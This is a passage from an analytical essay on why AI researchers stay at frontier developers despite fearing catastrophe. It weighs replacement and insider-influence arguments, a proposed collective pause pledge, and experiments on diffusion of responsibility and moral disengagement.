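Many worried employees think they can make the technology safer by taking part. Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He says frontier developers are well placed to set good standards for testing, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, among other things. He expects Anthropic to do more good in these ways than it does harm by speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of relying on the company to do these things when they would seriously damage its business.

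Carlsmith, who works on how Claude should behave, thinks that working at Anthropic could be right even if the company did more harm than good overall, as long as his own work helped. Similarly, a doctor in a badly run prison may improve the prisoners' lives without making the prison worth having. This defence is much easier for Carlsmith to make than for an engineer whose job is to make Claude more capable.

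In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a careless company in a hurry, where only ten employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. He argues that ten would be much better than none, because they could gather evidence of danger and introduce precautions that need few resources. They would have to avoid making anyone else's work harder, or managers would cancel the precautions.

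A commenter drawing on experience at Google replied that hardly any useful measures meet that condition. Another suggested that the company might learn to avoid hiring people with these worries. In Shlegeris's favour, even one person who notices a dangerous result may matter if nobody else is looking. But he also says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because so many people there would already try to introduce reasonable precautions. An employee who stays at Anthropic to argue for caution may therefore be doing so where it makes the least difference. Carlsmith acknowledges that too much safety talent may be gathering there and that he is adding to the problem.

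Ellen thinks even safety researchers at these companies do more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and correcting models can help the company sell them, and a reputation for safety helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and win over politicians. Managers can also reassign safety researchers to commercial work when competition gets tougher. Ellen also expects safety methods to fall further behind as models become more complex. The objection that safety work helps sell models is strong against work that makes a model more obedient, because customers will pay for obedience, but weaker against tests that give the company a reason to delay a release.

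A staff member of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, replied that working at a frontier developer can be the best step for some people, even in roles outside safety. In its guidance, the organisation nevertheless urges enormous care before joining a company that could do great harm. Ellen complained that readers could click through to job advertisements without seeing that guidance.

Another commenter on Ellen's essay argued that a worried person might do more good in capabilities than in safety. Capabilities staff see more of what the company is developing, and managers can't dismiss their warnings as the safety team doing its job. Coxon's resignation supports part of this, since people paid attention to him as someone who had trained the models, but he became influential by leaving. If an engineer's inside knowledge matters mainly when she goes public, that may justify joining and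 later resigning, but not staying indefinitely.

Influence also has to achieve something in the time available. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to do so. Carlsmith describes the most promising plan he knows as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. An alignment researcher can take this as a reason to work harder, but a capabilities researcher can't, because a faster pace leaves her colleagues less time to find a plan.

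### One researcher's share of the risk

Several of these reasons bear on whether one researcher's decision to stay makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The figures below are invented and show only how the answer depends on the assumptions.

If 10,000 researchers share equally in a 10% risk of extinction, each person's share is 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 8 billion people gives 80,000 expected deaths. This is an average weighted by probability, not a prediction that exactly 80,000 people will die. Yudkowsky and Soares say bridge engineers generally try to keep the chance of serious failure in fifty years below the same 1 in 100,000, though a bridge collapse would kill far fewer people than extinction.

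If a replacement would do 90% of the researcher's work, her leaving would remove only a tenth of her share, so by staying she is responsible for 8,000 expected deaths. If she also lowers the risk by 2 in a million, perhaps by persuading her team to run a test that her replacement would have skipped, she prevents 16,000 expected deaths. The net effect of her staying is then 8,000 fewer expected deaths.

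In general,

change in expected deaths from staying = 8 billion × [share × (1 − proportion replaced) − reduction in risk from her presence].

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Her share of the risk | Work a replacement would do | Risk her presence removes | Effect of staying on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 90% | 2 in a million | 8,000 fewer |
| 10 in a million | 90% | 0.5 in a million | 4,000 more |
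| 10 in a million | 50% | 2 in a million | 24,000 more |
| 100 in a million | 90% | 2 in a million | 64,000 more |

The last row could describe a senior researcher whose ideas shape the whole training run. She may also have more influence over safety than a junior colleague, but her staying would reduce the risk only if that influence were more than five times the figure in the table.

No survey measures any of these inputs. Someone could estimate how replaceable researchers are by following projects after people leave, but a risk reduction of 2 in a million is far too small to observe. A researcher who likes her job can justify staying by believing that her influence reduces risk by 2 in a million rather than 0.5 in a million, and no evidence could prove her wrong. The calculation is therefore a poor defence for anyone who has already decided to stay.

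Dividing the risk equally is also a simplification. If 9,999 researchers would cause the same disaster as 10,000, one person's departure changes nothing. If the disaster depends on whether a company finishes a model before governments agree on limits, a departure that delays the model by a few weeks could matter a great deal. Nobody knows which situation they are in, so an average share is a reasonable starting point, but it may be wrong by a large factor for any particular engineer.

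The calculation also assumes that a researcher who leaves does nothing else about AI. In the first row, staying lowers the risk by 1 in a million overall. If her testing models for a government or campaigning for a treaty would lower it by 3 in a million, she should leave. One critic of Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith could have had more effect as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic came from the chance that he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

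Some people would reject the calculation even with perfect figures. They may think it wrong to contribute to a serious danger, even if doing so prevents a larger one. Carlsmith accepts that a job with good consequences might still be morally impermissible, but believes that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to work there.

### Pay, shares and familiarity with risk

A researcher may also stay because she would lose too much by leaving. How much she would lose affects how harshly we should judge her, even if it doesn't make the work right. An engineer whose family would have to leave the country if she resigned has a better excuse than one who is already rich. But if a researcher believes that staying causes 8,000 expected deaths, hardly any salary would justify it.

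Marks's "commercial incentives" apply to both companies and individuals, and shares connect the two by giving employees a personal interest in the company's success. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong, an online forum, asked why he was comfortable accepting shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The reader thought anyone taking such a job should, as a basic precaution, make sure that reaching this conclusion couldn't cost them a fortune. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, but he recognised that the incentive could still distort his judgement.

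Yudkowsky and Soares consider a cynical explanation in which each engineer thinks everyone will probably die whatever he does, so he may as well be well paid until then. They think this contains some truth but oversimplifies how people behave. Elon Musk came close to this reasoning in 2025, when he said that AI was happening whether or not he took part and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Carlsmith presents nearly identical reasoning as an example of a bad justification. Even if other people will build AI anyway, wanting to be part of it doesn't make it safer.

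Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on people becoming used to extreme risk. They compare AI researchers with anaesthetists, whose patients died at a rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades. The rate looked low for surgery, so anaesthetists seem to have accepted it. In the 1980s, simple monitoring standards cut the rate by a factor of a hundred. A researcher whose colleagues casually discuss a 10% chance of extinction may likewise stop being shocked by it.

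Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many researchers accept the arguments without feeling that the danger is real, and are too optimistic about a favourite solution. They think founders were an unusual group, because people who took the danger seriously enough in 2015 didn't start AI companies. They base these explanations partly on conversations with people who went on to run the companies, but acknowledge that they are guesses. The point about founders may not apply to an engineer who joined in 2025, when extinction was already a common topic at work.

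### A pledge to stop together

Some researchers may continue because they feel powerless alone, but would stop if enough others did. In 2023, commenters on *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* suggested a strike or a union, though one expected strikers to get fired. When Coxon resigned, he asked other researchers to think twice about their work and consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

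*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a way to find out how many researchers would act together. Each would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but accept only safety projects. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying staff about what they would sign and what would prevent them. The author had no capacity to lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up.

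If the survey found enough support, a website would collect pledges under real names, check where people worked, and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Even a pledge that never took effect could show the public how many researchers were willing to give something up to slow AI down.

The condition is hard to meet because it depends on the company with the least support. "Pacing the Frontier" had 533 signatories from Anthropic but only 62 from Meta on its first day. If they had all signed the pledge instead and N had been 100, Meta would have fallen short and nobody would have had to stop. The proposed list of companies also includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause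 would fail without xAI's staff.

Several things could discourage researchers from signing:

- They could lose their jobs if they walked out against their managers' wishes, and their reputations and careers could suffer.
- Some couldn't afford to go without pay for K months.
- Employees in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.
- Staff in China could face government scrutiny and penalties beyond dismissal.
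- Some might doubt that a pause would do any good.

The visa problem could affect many people. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, although some will have become citizens or permanent residents. Organisers would also have to check, without alerting their employers, that respondents worked at the companies, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do this.

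These barriers make a refusal hard to interpret. An engineer who won't sign may believe that her work is harmless, or she may be afraid of losing her visa. The survey could separate these reasons by asking whether she would stop if 100 people at every company did, and then whether she would if her pay and visa were also guaranteed. It could also ask whether she would stop even if the Chinese companies didn't. An engineer who would sign only once her pay and visa were safe is mainly concerned about losing them, while one who would stop only if the Chinese companies did is mainly concerned about the race. Someone who refused under every condition could hardly say that she continues only because she can't change anything alone.

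Agreement would need to be interpreted with similar caution. If N is so high that nobody expects it to be reached, people risk almost nothing by promising to stop, and may sign to look responsible. Willingness to sign at a low N would be much better evidence, especially if respondents knew the pledge might take effect within weeks.

Delay could also make the pledge less useful. A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case even a large walkout would do little. The proposal's author replied that the companies are generally thought to still need their researchers, but accepted that those researchers may not be able to make a major difference for much longer.

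## Experiments on shared responsibility and replacement

A researcher who says that someone else would do her job if she left may be giving her real reason for staying, or an excuse found afterwards. Surveys and interviews can't easily separate the two, because nobody can observe what she would do if she were irreplaceable. Experimenters can get better evidence by comparing people who act alone with people who act in a group, while keeping the harm and the reward the same.

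If people behave worse in the group, there are two possible explanations. Their choice may matter less, because others will cause or prevent the harm anyway. Or the same choice, with the same effect, may feel less wrong because others share in it. Suppose an engineer learns that her project would end if she left. If she had stayed only because leaving seemed useless, she now has a reason to go. If she had stayed because she felt less to blame when 300 colleagues shared the responsibility, the news may not change her mind, since they would still share it.

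### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese and that none had intervened. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether a larger number of witnesses makes each one less likely to intervene.

Darley and Latané had each participant, a student at New York University, sit alone in a room and discuss personal problems with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of the recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the participant believed were listening.

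| Other listeners | Participants | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed she was the only listener eventually went for help, but only 62% (eight of 13) of those who believed four others were listening did. The groups were so small that the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference between them is too large to put down to chance.

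Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when several people could act. The students who stayed in their rooms still seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended. Personality tests, including one that measured acceptance of social responsibility, did not predict who would help. A capabilities researcher who expresses worry but does nothing may likewise be sincerely concerned.

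The students also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected what they did, but the results suggest that it had. The explanations AI researchers give for their own conduct in interviews and public statements could be mistaken in the same way, because people may not notice that they are relying on others.

A student with four other listeners could reasonably think that one of them had already gone for help, in which case her own report would add little. She could also expect less blame if nobody went. Darley and Latané mention both explanations, but their experiment cannot show which is right because it changes both factors at once.

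Having more witnesses did not necessarily make the victim less likely to get help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. This gives about an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra people almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance. However, help would have come later from a larger group. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a single listener and no chance from a group of five.

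### Eight people and eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) studies cases in which one person acting badly is enough to cause harm, whereas in an emergency one person acting well can be enough to help. These cases are closer to the replacement argument, the claim that refusing is pointless because someone else would do the work.

They offered 252 people, mainly undergraduates, €10 each to let a healthy young mouse die. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 who decided alone, each about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight about eight mice. Anyone who took the money received €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person took it, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others were choosing. In these groups, 58.6% took the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals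 that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let the value of €10 to a participant be 1, let c be what the death of the mice costs her morally on the same scale, and let p be the probability that everyone else refuses. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die, and she is left with 1 − c. If she refuses, they still die with probability 1 − p, so on average she is left with −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good when

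1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p.

Someone who decides alone has p = 1, so she takes the money only if she values the mouse's life at €10 or less. If someone in a group thinks there is a 10% chance that all the others will refuse, she takes the money even if she values the eight mice at €100. In this model, the deaths trouble her equally whoever causes them. She takes the money only because refusing would probably not save the mice, and sharing the blame plays no part.

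The answers fit the model fairly well. Participants who thought their own choice was less likely to be decisive were much more likely to take the money. But about 18% of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing refused anyway. They seem to have followed a rule against killing, whatever the consequences.

All the mice in all 16 groups died, mostly because a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused to kill them. Even if people in groups had refused as often as people alone, 54% of the time, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1% of groups. Individual behaviour changed much less than the group result suggests. With samples of this size, the true increase in the share of people who didn't refuse could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points.

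A second experiment strengthens the finding. Falk and colleagues gave 481 new participants, again mainly undergraduates, a choice between taking €10 and leaving €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. In the groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone refused the money and nothing if anyone took it. Members of some groups decided simultaneously, while members of others decided in turn and saw the earlier choices. Most participants then had an unexpected second round.

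| How people decided | Participants | Took the money, first round | Took the money, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 121 | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| In a group, all at once | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in each turn-taking group | 30 | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the first round, the people who went first could still hope that the others would follow their example, and they behaved much like those who decided alone. Once someone had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95% of the people after them took the money too, which did no further harm. Of those who decided while the donation was still intact, 32% took it. Between rounds, most of the people who had gone first and refused learned that someone after them had destroyed the donation, and many no longer refused in the second round.

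Experience had this effect partly because participants had at first overestimated how likely others were to refuse the money. When everyone chose at once in the first round, the chance that seven randomly chosen people would all refuse was 0.22%. Participants' average estimate was far higher, even after they had seen their group fail once. This error made them behave better, so a more accurate view of how replaceable they were would probably have led more of them to take the money.

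However, beliefs and choices could be linked even if neither caused the other, because people may assume that others share their reluctance to kill a mouse or their selfishness. People might also tell themselves that others will take the money so that they can take it too. Falk and colleagues tested this second explanation by asking 87 people who did not face the choice to predict what others would do, with €2 for an accurate answer. Their average estimates were close to the participants' own, so self-serving beliefs don't seem to be the main cause.

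A cleaner test would directly vary the chance that refusing the money saves the mice. Some participants would decide alone, with a roll of the dice giving their refusal only a 10% chance of saving the mice. Others would have the same 10% chance because of what seven other people may do. If both groups take the money equally often, only the chance of making a difference matters. If the second group takes it more often, the presence of other people has an effect of its own. Falk and colleagues mention such a comparison as a possible extension, but warn that a group member might also take the money because she resents being the only one who gives it up.

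### Markets with and without replacement

In an earlier study, Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral concerns, according to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). People who bargained with others over money and a mouse's life were more willing to let the mouse die than people who decided alone.

The economists Breyer and Weimann (2013) disputed this conclusion in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, arguing that the results should be read "in exactly the opposite way". Another problem is that Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that the difference disappeared when Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had participants make both kinds of decision repeatedly. The 2013 experiment is therefore weak evidence that trading by itself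 makes people care less about harm.

The experiment is also a poor test of the replacement argument, because each person could trade only once, and in every pair of people who traded, at least one could have reduced the total harm by refusing. Ziegler and colleagues ran markets in which each trade cancelled part of a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They compared markets like the earlier one with a market in which any trader could supply or buy everything on offer, so that nobody could reduce the harm alone.

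When traders could replace one another completely, 83% tried to make trades that gained them almost nothing and did comparatively great harm. Only 16% did so when everyone could trade just once, and 32% did when each person could trade three times but still had some power to reduce the total. With full replacement, the amount of trade was about what one would expect if traders didn't care about the vaccines at all.

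Ziegler and colleagues found just as much harmful trade in groups made up entirely of people with middling moral preferences. The possibility of replacement was enough to change how ordinary participants behaved, even without a few unscrupulous traders to take over the market. People sometimes fear a similar takeover in research, with careless researchers replacing careful ones who leave.

The experimenters also gave traders information from earlier sessions, chosen so that some expected more competitors to be active than others did. Those who expected more competition traded more. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment, because the experimenters changed the traders' beliefs rather than only recording them.

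The same team measured separately how people judged the trades. On average, participants thought harmful trading was about equally inappropriate in all the markets, and slightly less inappropriate than the same choice made alone. Greater acceptance therefore doesn't explain why people traded more in the market with full replacement, where they broke a norm they still recognised. This fits the idea that they traded because refusing would achieve nothing, but they may also have felt less guilt, since someone can call an act inappropriate and still feel little guilt about her own part in it.

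### When the excuse changes but the effect does not

Testing the second explanation, that an act can feel less wrong even when its effect is the same, requires a different kind of experiment. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary study of 2,369 German adults, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) kept the consequences fixed and varied what participants read.

In one of the study's three choices, participants could take a cheap flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train that produced less carbon dioxide. The trip was imaginary, but for one in five participants, one of their choices had real consequences. Someone who had picked the flight might receive €25, and someone who had picked the train might trigger a donation that cut emissions by 156 kilograms. One group read some facts, including that the flight would go ahead anyway. Another read the same facts and a reminder that if they didn't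 take the flight, someone else might.

People who read the reminder were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than a control group that read neither the reminder nor the facts. The facts alone had no significant effect. The reminder also seemed to make people more likely to choose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one, though this result was less certain, and it had no clear effect on their choice of apples.

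Nobody else could have replaced these participants, since one person's choice had no effect on another's donation. The result suggests that an excuse can influence people even when it is false. But participants may have answered as though they were booking a real trip, where someone else might well take the seat. Danzer and Holzmann also compared each group with the control group, not directly with the group that read only the facts, so the effect of the reminder alone is uncertain.

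A third group read that if they didn't take the flight, their seat might stay empty and go to waste. This implies that another passenger might not replace them, yet it raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, more than twice as much as the sentence about replacement did. People seem to have responded to more than the likelihood of replacement. However, both sentences imply that the plane will pollute with or without them, so believing that their choice makes no difference could still explain part of the effect.

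People can also feel less responsible for a harm, without reducing it, by avoiding knowledge of it. Dana, Weber and Kuang's 2007 experiments are the standard source for "moral wiggle room", the freedom people find to act selfishly when a situation gives them an excuse. For example, someone who doesn't find out whether the option that pays her more hurts another person can choose it without feeling that she chose to hurt anyone.

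A capabilities engineer at an AI company might choose not to read the results of a dangerous-capability test, though she is free to, because they are the safety team's business. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, a technical lead did something similar when he was glad to "turn a blind eye" to how defence customers used his software. The engineer can't justify her choice by saying that someone else would do her job if she didn't, because ignoring the results doesn't make her work matter less.

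A clear social norm may limit these excuses. According to Danzer and Holzmann's summary, Bartling and Özdemir found in 2023 that being able to say "someone else would do it" had little effect on moral behaviour, largely because social norms worked against it. The conference paper *If I don't buy it, someone else will* (2024) likewise concludes from earlier work that the argument's influence depends strongly on norms and on whether people think their own choice is decisive. But a norm isn't always enough, since the traders in Ziegler's market recognised one and broke it anyway.

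This disagreement matters for AI because researchers have a stronger norm against some kinds of work than others. For example, most machine learning researchers in the 2019 survey opposed work on autonomous weapons. A weapons engineer who argued that a colleague would replace him might persuade few of his peers. At a frontier developer, where most people work on making models more capable, colleagues would resist the same argument much less.

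The replacement argument may be factually correct even when people use it as an excuse. In a dissertation on carbon emissions, Holzmann (2026) found that total harm rose when another consumer could take the place of someone who abstained. He attributes the increase to replacements stepping in, not to people abstaining less because they expected to be replaced. Likewise, an engineer could be right that her company would fill her job, even if that isn't why she stays.

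### From mice to AI companies

Darley and Latané mostly studied students, as did Falk and colleagues, while Danzer and Holzmann studied the German public. None of these participants had trained for years to do the task or risked their career by refusing it. An engineer who resigns from a frontier developer gives up far more than €10, so she has a stronger motive to believe that resigning would achieve nothing. But the harm she fears is also far worse than the death of eight mice. Under Falk and colleagues' model, even a small chance that her resignation would prevent a catastrophe could outweigh her salary.

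Participants in the laboratory also had more secrecy than AI researchers do. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes, so neither the other participants nor the staff who handed out the money knew what anyone had earned. AI researchers' friends and colleagues know where they work. This could restrain researchers whose friends disapprove, but it could encourage those whose closest friends all work at the same company.

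Killing a mouse for €10 also had no good purpose, whereas many AI researchers believe that their work will cure diseases or that their employer is safer than its rivals. Falk and colleagues give a political example of the second belief. In 2016, Boris Johnson defended British arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other, less scrupulous Western countries would take over the trade. None of the mouse or charity experiments let participants claim that they would cause the harm more carefully than their replacements, so the results can't show how people respond to the version of the replacement argument that AI companies use most.

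The most important difference may be how individual choices add up to harm. In the mouse experiment, seven refusals out of eight achieved nothing. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer may slow its work slightly. If so, her choice has some effect even if her colleagues stay, and she may underestimate that effect if she thinks of herself as one of the eight people deciding about the mice.

Reporting a danger is closer to the seizure in Darley and Latané's experiment, since one person speaking up can be enough. If 20 engineers see a model behave alarmingly in a test and each assumes that another will tell management, they may all keep quiet for a while even if they are all worried. In the experiment, someone usually went for help eventually, but a company that releases models within weeks of testing them may not give its engineers that much time.

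## Moral disengagement among engineers in large organisations

Participants in the experiments on shared responsibility left after making their choices, but an engineer who thinks her work may be dangerous has to return to it every day, perhaps for years, without thinking badly of herself. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people manage this.

Bandura (1999) argues in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But they can break those standards and feel little guilt if they come to see the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims differently. Bandura describes eight ways people do this.

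| Mechanism | What the person does | What an engineer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | "We skipped the last tests so that patients could have the device sooner." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a milder name | "The reactor had an energetic disassembly." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | "The factory upriver leaks far more than ours." |
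| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to someone in authority | "My manager told me to ship it." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over a group | "Forty of us worked on that bridge." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, doubts or plays down the harm | "Hardly anyone got hurt, and the reports exaggerate." |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than fully human | "The night shift are just pickers. They don't get tired like we do." |
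| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims | "They should have chosen better passwords." |

According to Bandura, "energetic disassembly" really was the nuclear power industry's term for an explosion. The other remarks are invented.

Moral justification, euphemistic labelling and advantageous comparison all make the act itself look better. Bandura thinks they are the most powerful way to disengage when combined, because someone who believes a harmful act serves a high purpose can feel proud of it as well as free from guilt. He also counts it as euphemism to describe events as if nobody had caused them, as in "Mistakes happened during the release".

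Bandura distinguishes a person's duty to her superiors from her accountability for the effects of what she does. An engineer who works until midnight to keep a training run on schedule has a strong sense of duty to her team, but she may still feel no responsibility for what people later do with the model. Bandura thinks large harmful projects depend on such people, since staff with no sense of duty would stop working when nobody was watching.

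Distance also makes harm easier to ignore. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, fewer people obeyed orders to hurt someone when they could see and hear the victim. AI engineers can't see the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they have to rely on arguments or numbers to take the danger seriously.

People usually disengage gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but eventually "it was just another job". If AI researchers change in the same way, one who joins a company saying she would refuse a certain project may later accept it without noticing that she has changed her mind.

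### Measuring the tendency to disengage

Some people disengage more readily than others. Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, developed a short questionnaire to measure this tendency in adults. They started with 74 statements, tried them out on 454 people in full-time jobs, and eventually settled on eight, one for each mechanism. Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale, and their average rating is their score. The statements that the team considered for the final versions included:

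- "It is okay to spread rumors to defend those you care about" (moral justification)
- "In contexts where everyone cheats, there's no reason not to" (diffusion of responsibility)
- "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal" (distortion of consequences).

Moore and colleagues deliberately chose everyday behaviour so that any adult could answer. They then compared people's scores with four kinds of misconduct.

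| Participants | Misconduct | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| About 240 American undergraduates | Cheating, lying and stealing that they admitted a month later | 0.31 |
| About 250 business students | Saying they would send a client a fraudulent fax if their boss asked | 0.23 |
| 225 American undergraduates | In an imagined job, blaming a subordinate for an error to save their own bonus | 0.23 |
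| About 130 employees | Misconduct that a supervisor reported | 0.47 |
| The same employees | Misconduct that a coworker reported | 0.52 |

Across the four studies, the average correlation between scores and misconduct was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that scores predict misconduct perfectly. At that level, roughly 60% of people with above-average scores would also be above average in misconduct, compared with 40% of those with below-average scores.

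In the fax study, 18% of the students said they would send it. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds by 2.15, so a student with an 18% chance of sending the fax would have about a 32% chance if she scored one point higher. That difference matters to a bank with thousands of traders, but it is too small to identify which of them will commit fraud.

Moral disengagement scores predicted misconduct better than most of the other traits Moore and colleagues measured, including empathy and skill in moral reasoning. However, three of the four studies relied on students' own reports or on hypothetical decisions. The results for employees are more convincing because other people rated their conduct, though coworkers miss a lot. None of the studies looked at engineers as a group.

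In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combined the results of earlier research on moral disengagement at work. They found that euphemistic labelling had a stronger effect on misconduct than diffusion of responsibility or moral justification. They suggest that diffusion may matter more in teams, where people can easily blame the group. Training a frontier model is team work, unlike most expense fraud, so the overall ranking may not apply to AI companies.

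### Many hands inside one organisation

The questionnaire measures a tendency that people bring to work, but an organisation can make disengagement easier or harder. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida, 2024) treats disengagement as something that both individuals and organisations can do. Hierarchies let people hold a superior responsible, and teams let them share the blame with colleagues.

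These arrangements can also leave outsiders unable to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) introduced the term "problem of many hands" for this difficulty in an article about public officials. He rejected two common solutions, which were to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything, or to hold the whole group responsible without distinguishing between its members. He argued that individuals can still be responsible for what they personally cause, provided they don't act in ignorance or under compulsion.

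In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one engineer, it also excuses the colleague who would have taken her place, and the one after him, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same. An engineer who restarts a training run when chips fail meets this test, even if a colleague would otherwise have restarted it within the hour.

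Thompson's test concerns blame for what has already happened, so it doesn't show that the engineer should resign. Her resignation might achieve nothing, but that alone wouldn't make her blameless if she stayed and the model later caused harm.

AI researchers often make the stronger claim that someone else would do the work *worse*. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes whose host doesn't vouch for their accuracy, reports that Thompson was more sympathetic to this claim. His example was Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out someone who would do more harm. Someone in Gerstein's position denies that the choice made a difference but also gives a reason for it, and that reason is only as good as the evidence about the likely replacement.

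Dividing work into small tasks can weaken people's sense of responsibility because each task seems harmless. Bandura observes that people then focus on doing their own part efficiently instead of asking whether it is right, much as the engineers interviewed about modular software did. But a narrow task can also make responsibility clearer. If one engineer alone checks whether a model will help someone make a weapon, she can't assume a colleague has done it. Thompson similarly recommends describing outcomes precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill as a whole, but quite easy to say who left out the usual precautions when drilling the well.

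Approval chains have mixed effects too. If five managers must sign off a release, each may sign because the other four will. Bandura thinks people in the middle of a hierarchy disengage most easily, since they neither make the decision nor see the harm. Those at the top may avoid asking questions so that they can later say they didn't know. Thompson would not accept that excuse from a chief executive who pressed staff to finish quickly, because the executive should have expected them to take risks with safety. A company could make signatures more meaningful by requiring each manager to record what she checked and what result would have made her refuse to sign.

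A specialised safety team can make everyone else feel that safety is no longer their concern. Yet Thompson wants organisations to appoint specific people to watch for structural faults and to correct them or recommend changes. If those people fail to act, it is clear whom to hold responsible, even when a disaster has many causes.

Thompson says such overseers need both independence and knowledge, and admits that the two conflict. People inside an organisation learn about its weaknesses from friends and colleagues, but they also come to depend on those people. A safety team at a frontier developer probably knows far more about the models than any regulator, but the company pays its members and may give them shares. Even if the team can only recommend a delay, it could make responsibility clearer, provided that a named executive has to accept or reject the recommendation in writing.

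The way a company investigates its failures can also obscure individual responsibility. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said a list of names would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this restraint had serious drawbacks, because investigators have to identify individual errors before they can tell which faults are structural. An AI company that blames every incident on "the process" may likewise never find out whether the process failed or someone ignored it.

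### Engineering students and public welfare

Engineers may also start to care less about the public before they take their first job. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed students at four colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined over the course of their engineering education. She tracked how much importance they gave to their ethical duties as professionals, to knowing what effects technology has and how people use machines, and to being socially conscious. The survey included their views on improving society and helping people in need, according to a Rice University press release, *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013).

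Students also rated ethical and social issues as less central to their programmes than mathematics and science, according to UNC Charlotte's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*. In her slides on the study, Cech links the decline to three beliefs: that engineering stands apart from politics, that technical and social matters are separate, and that people succeed through talent and effort alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, she says a single ethics course may be part of the problem if students see it as separate from "real" engineering. She would teach ethics within technical courses instead.

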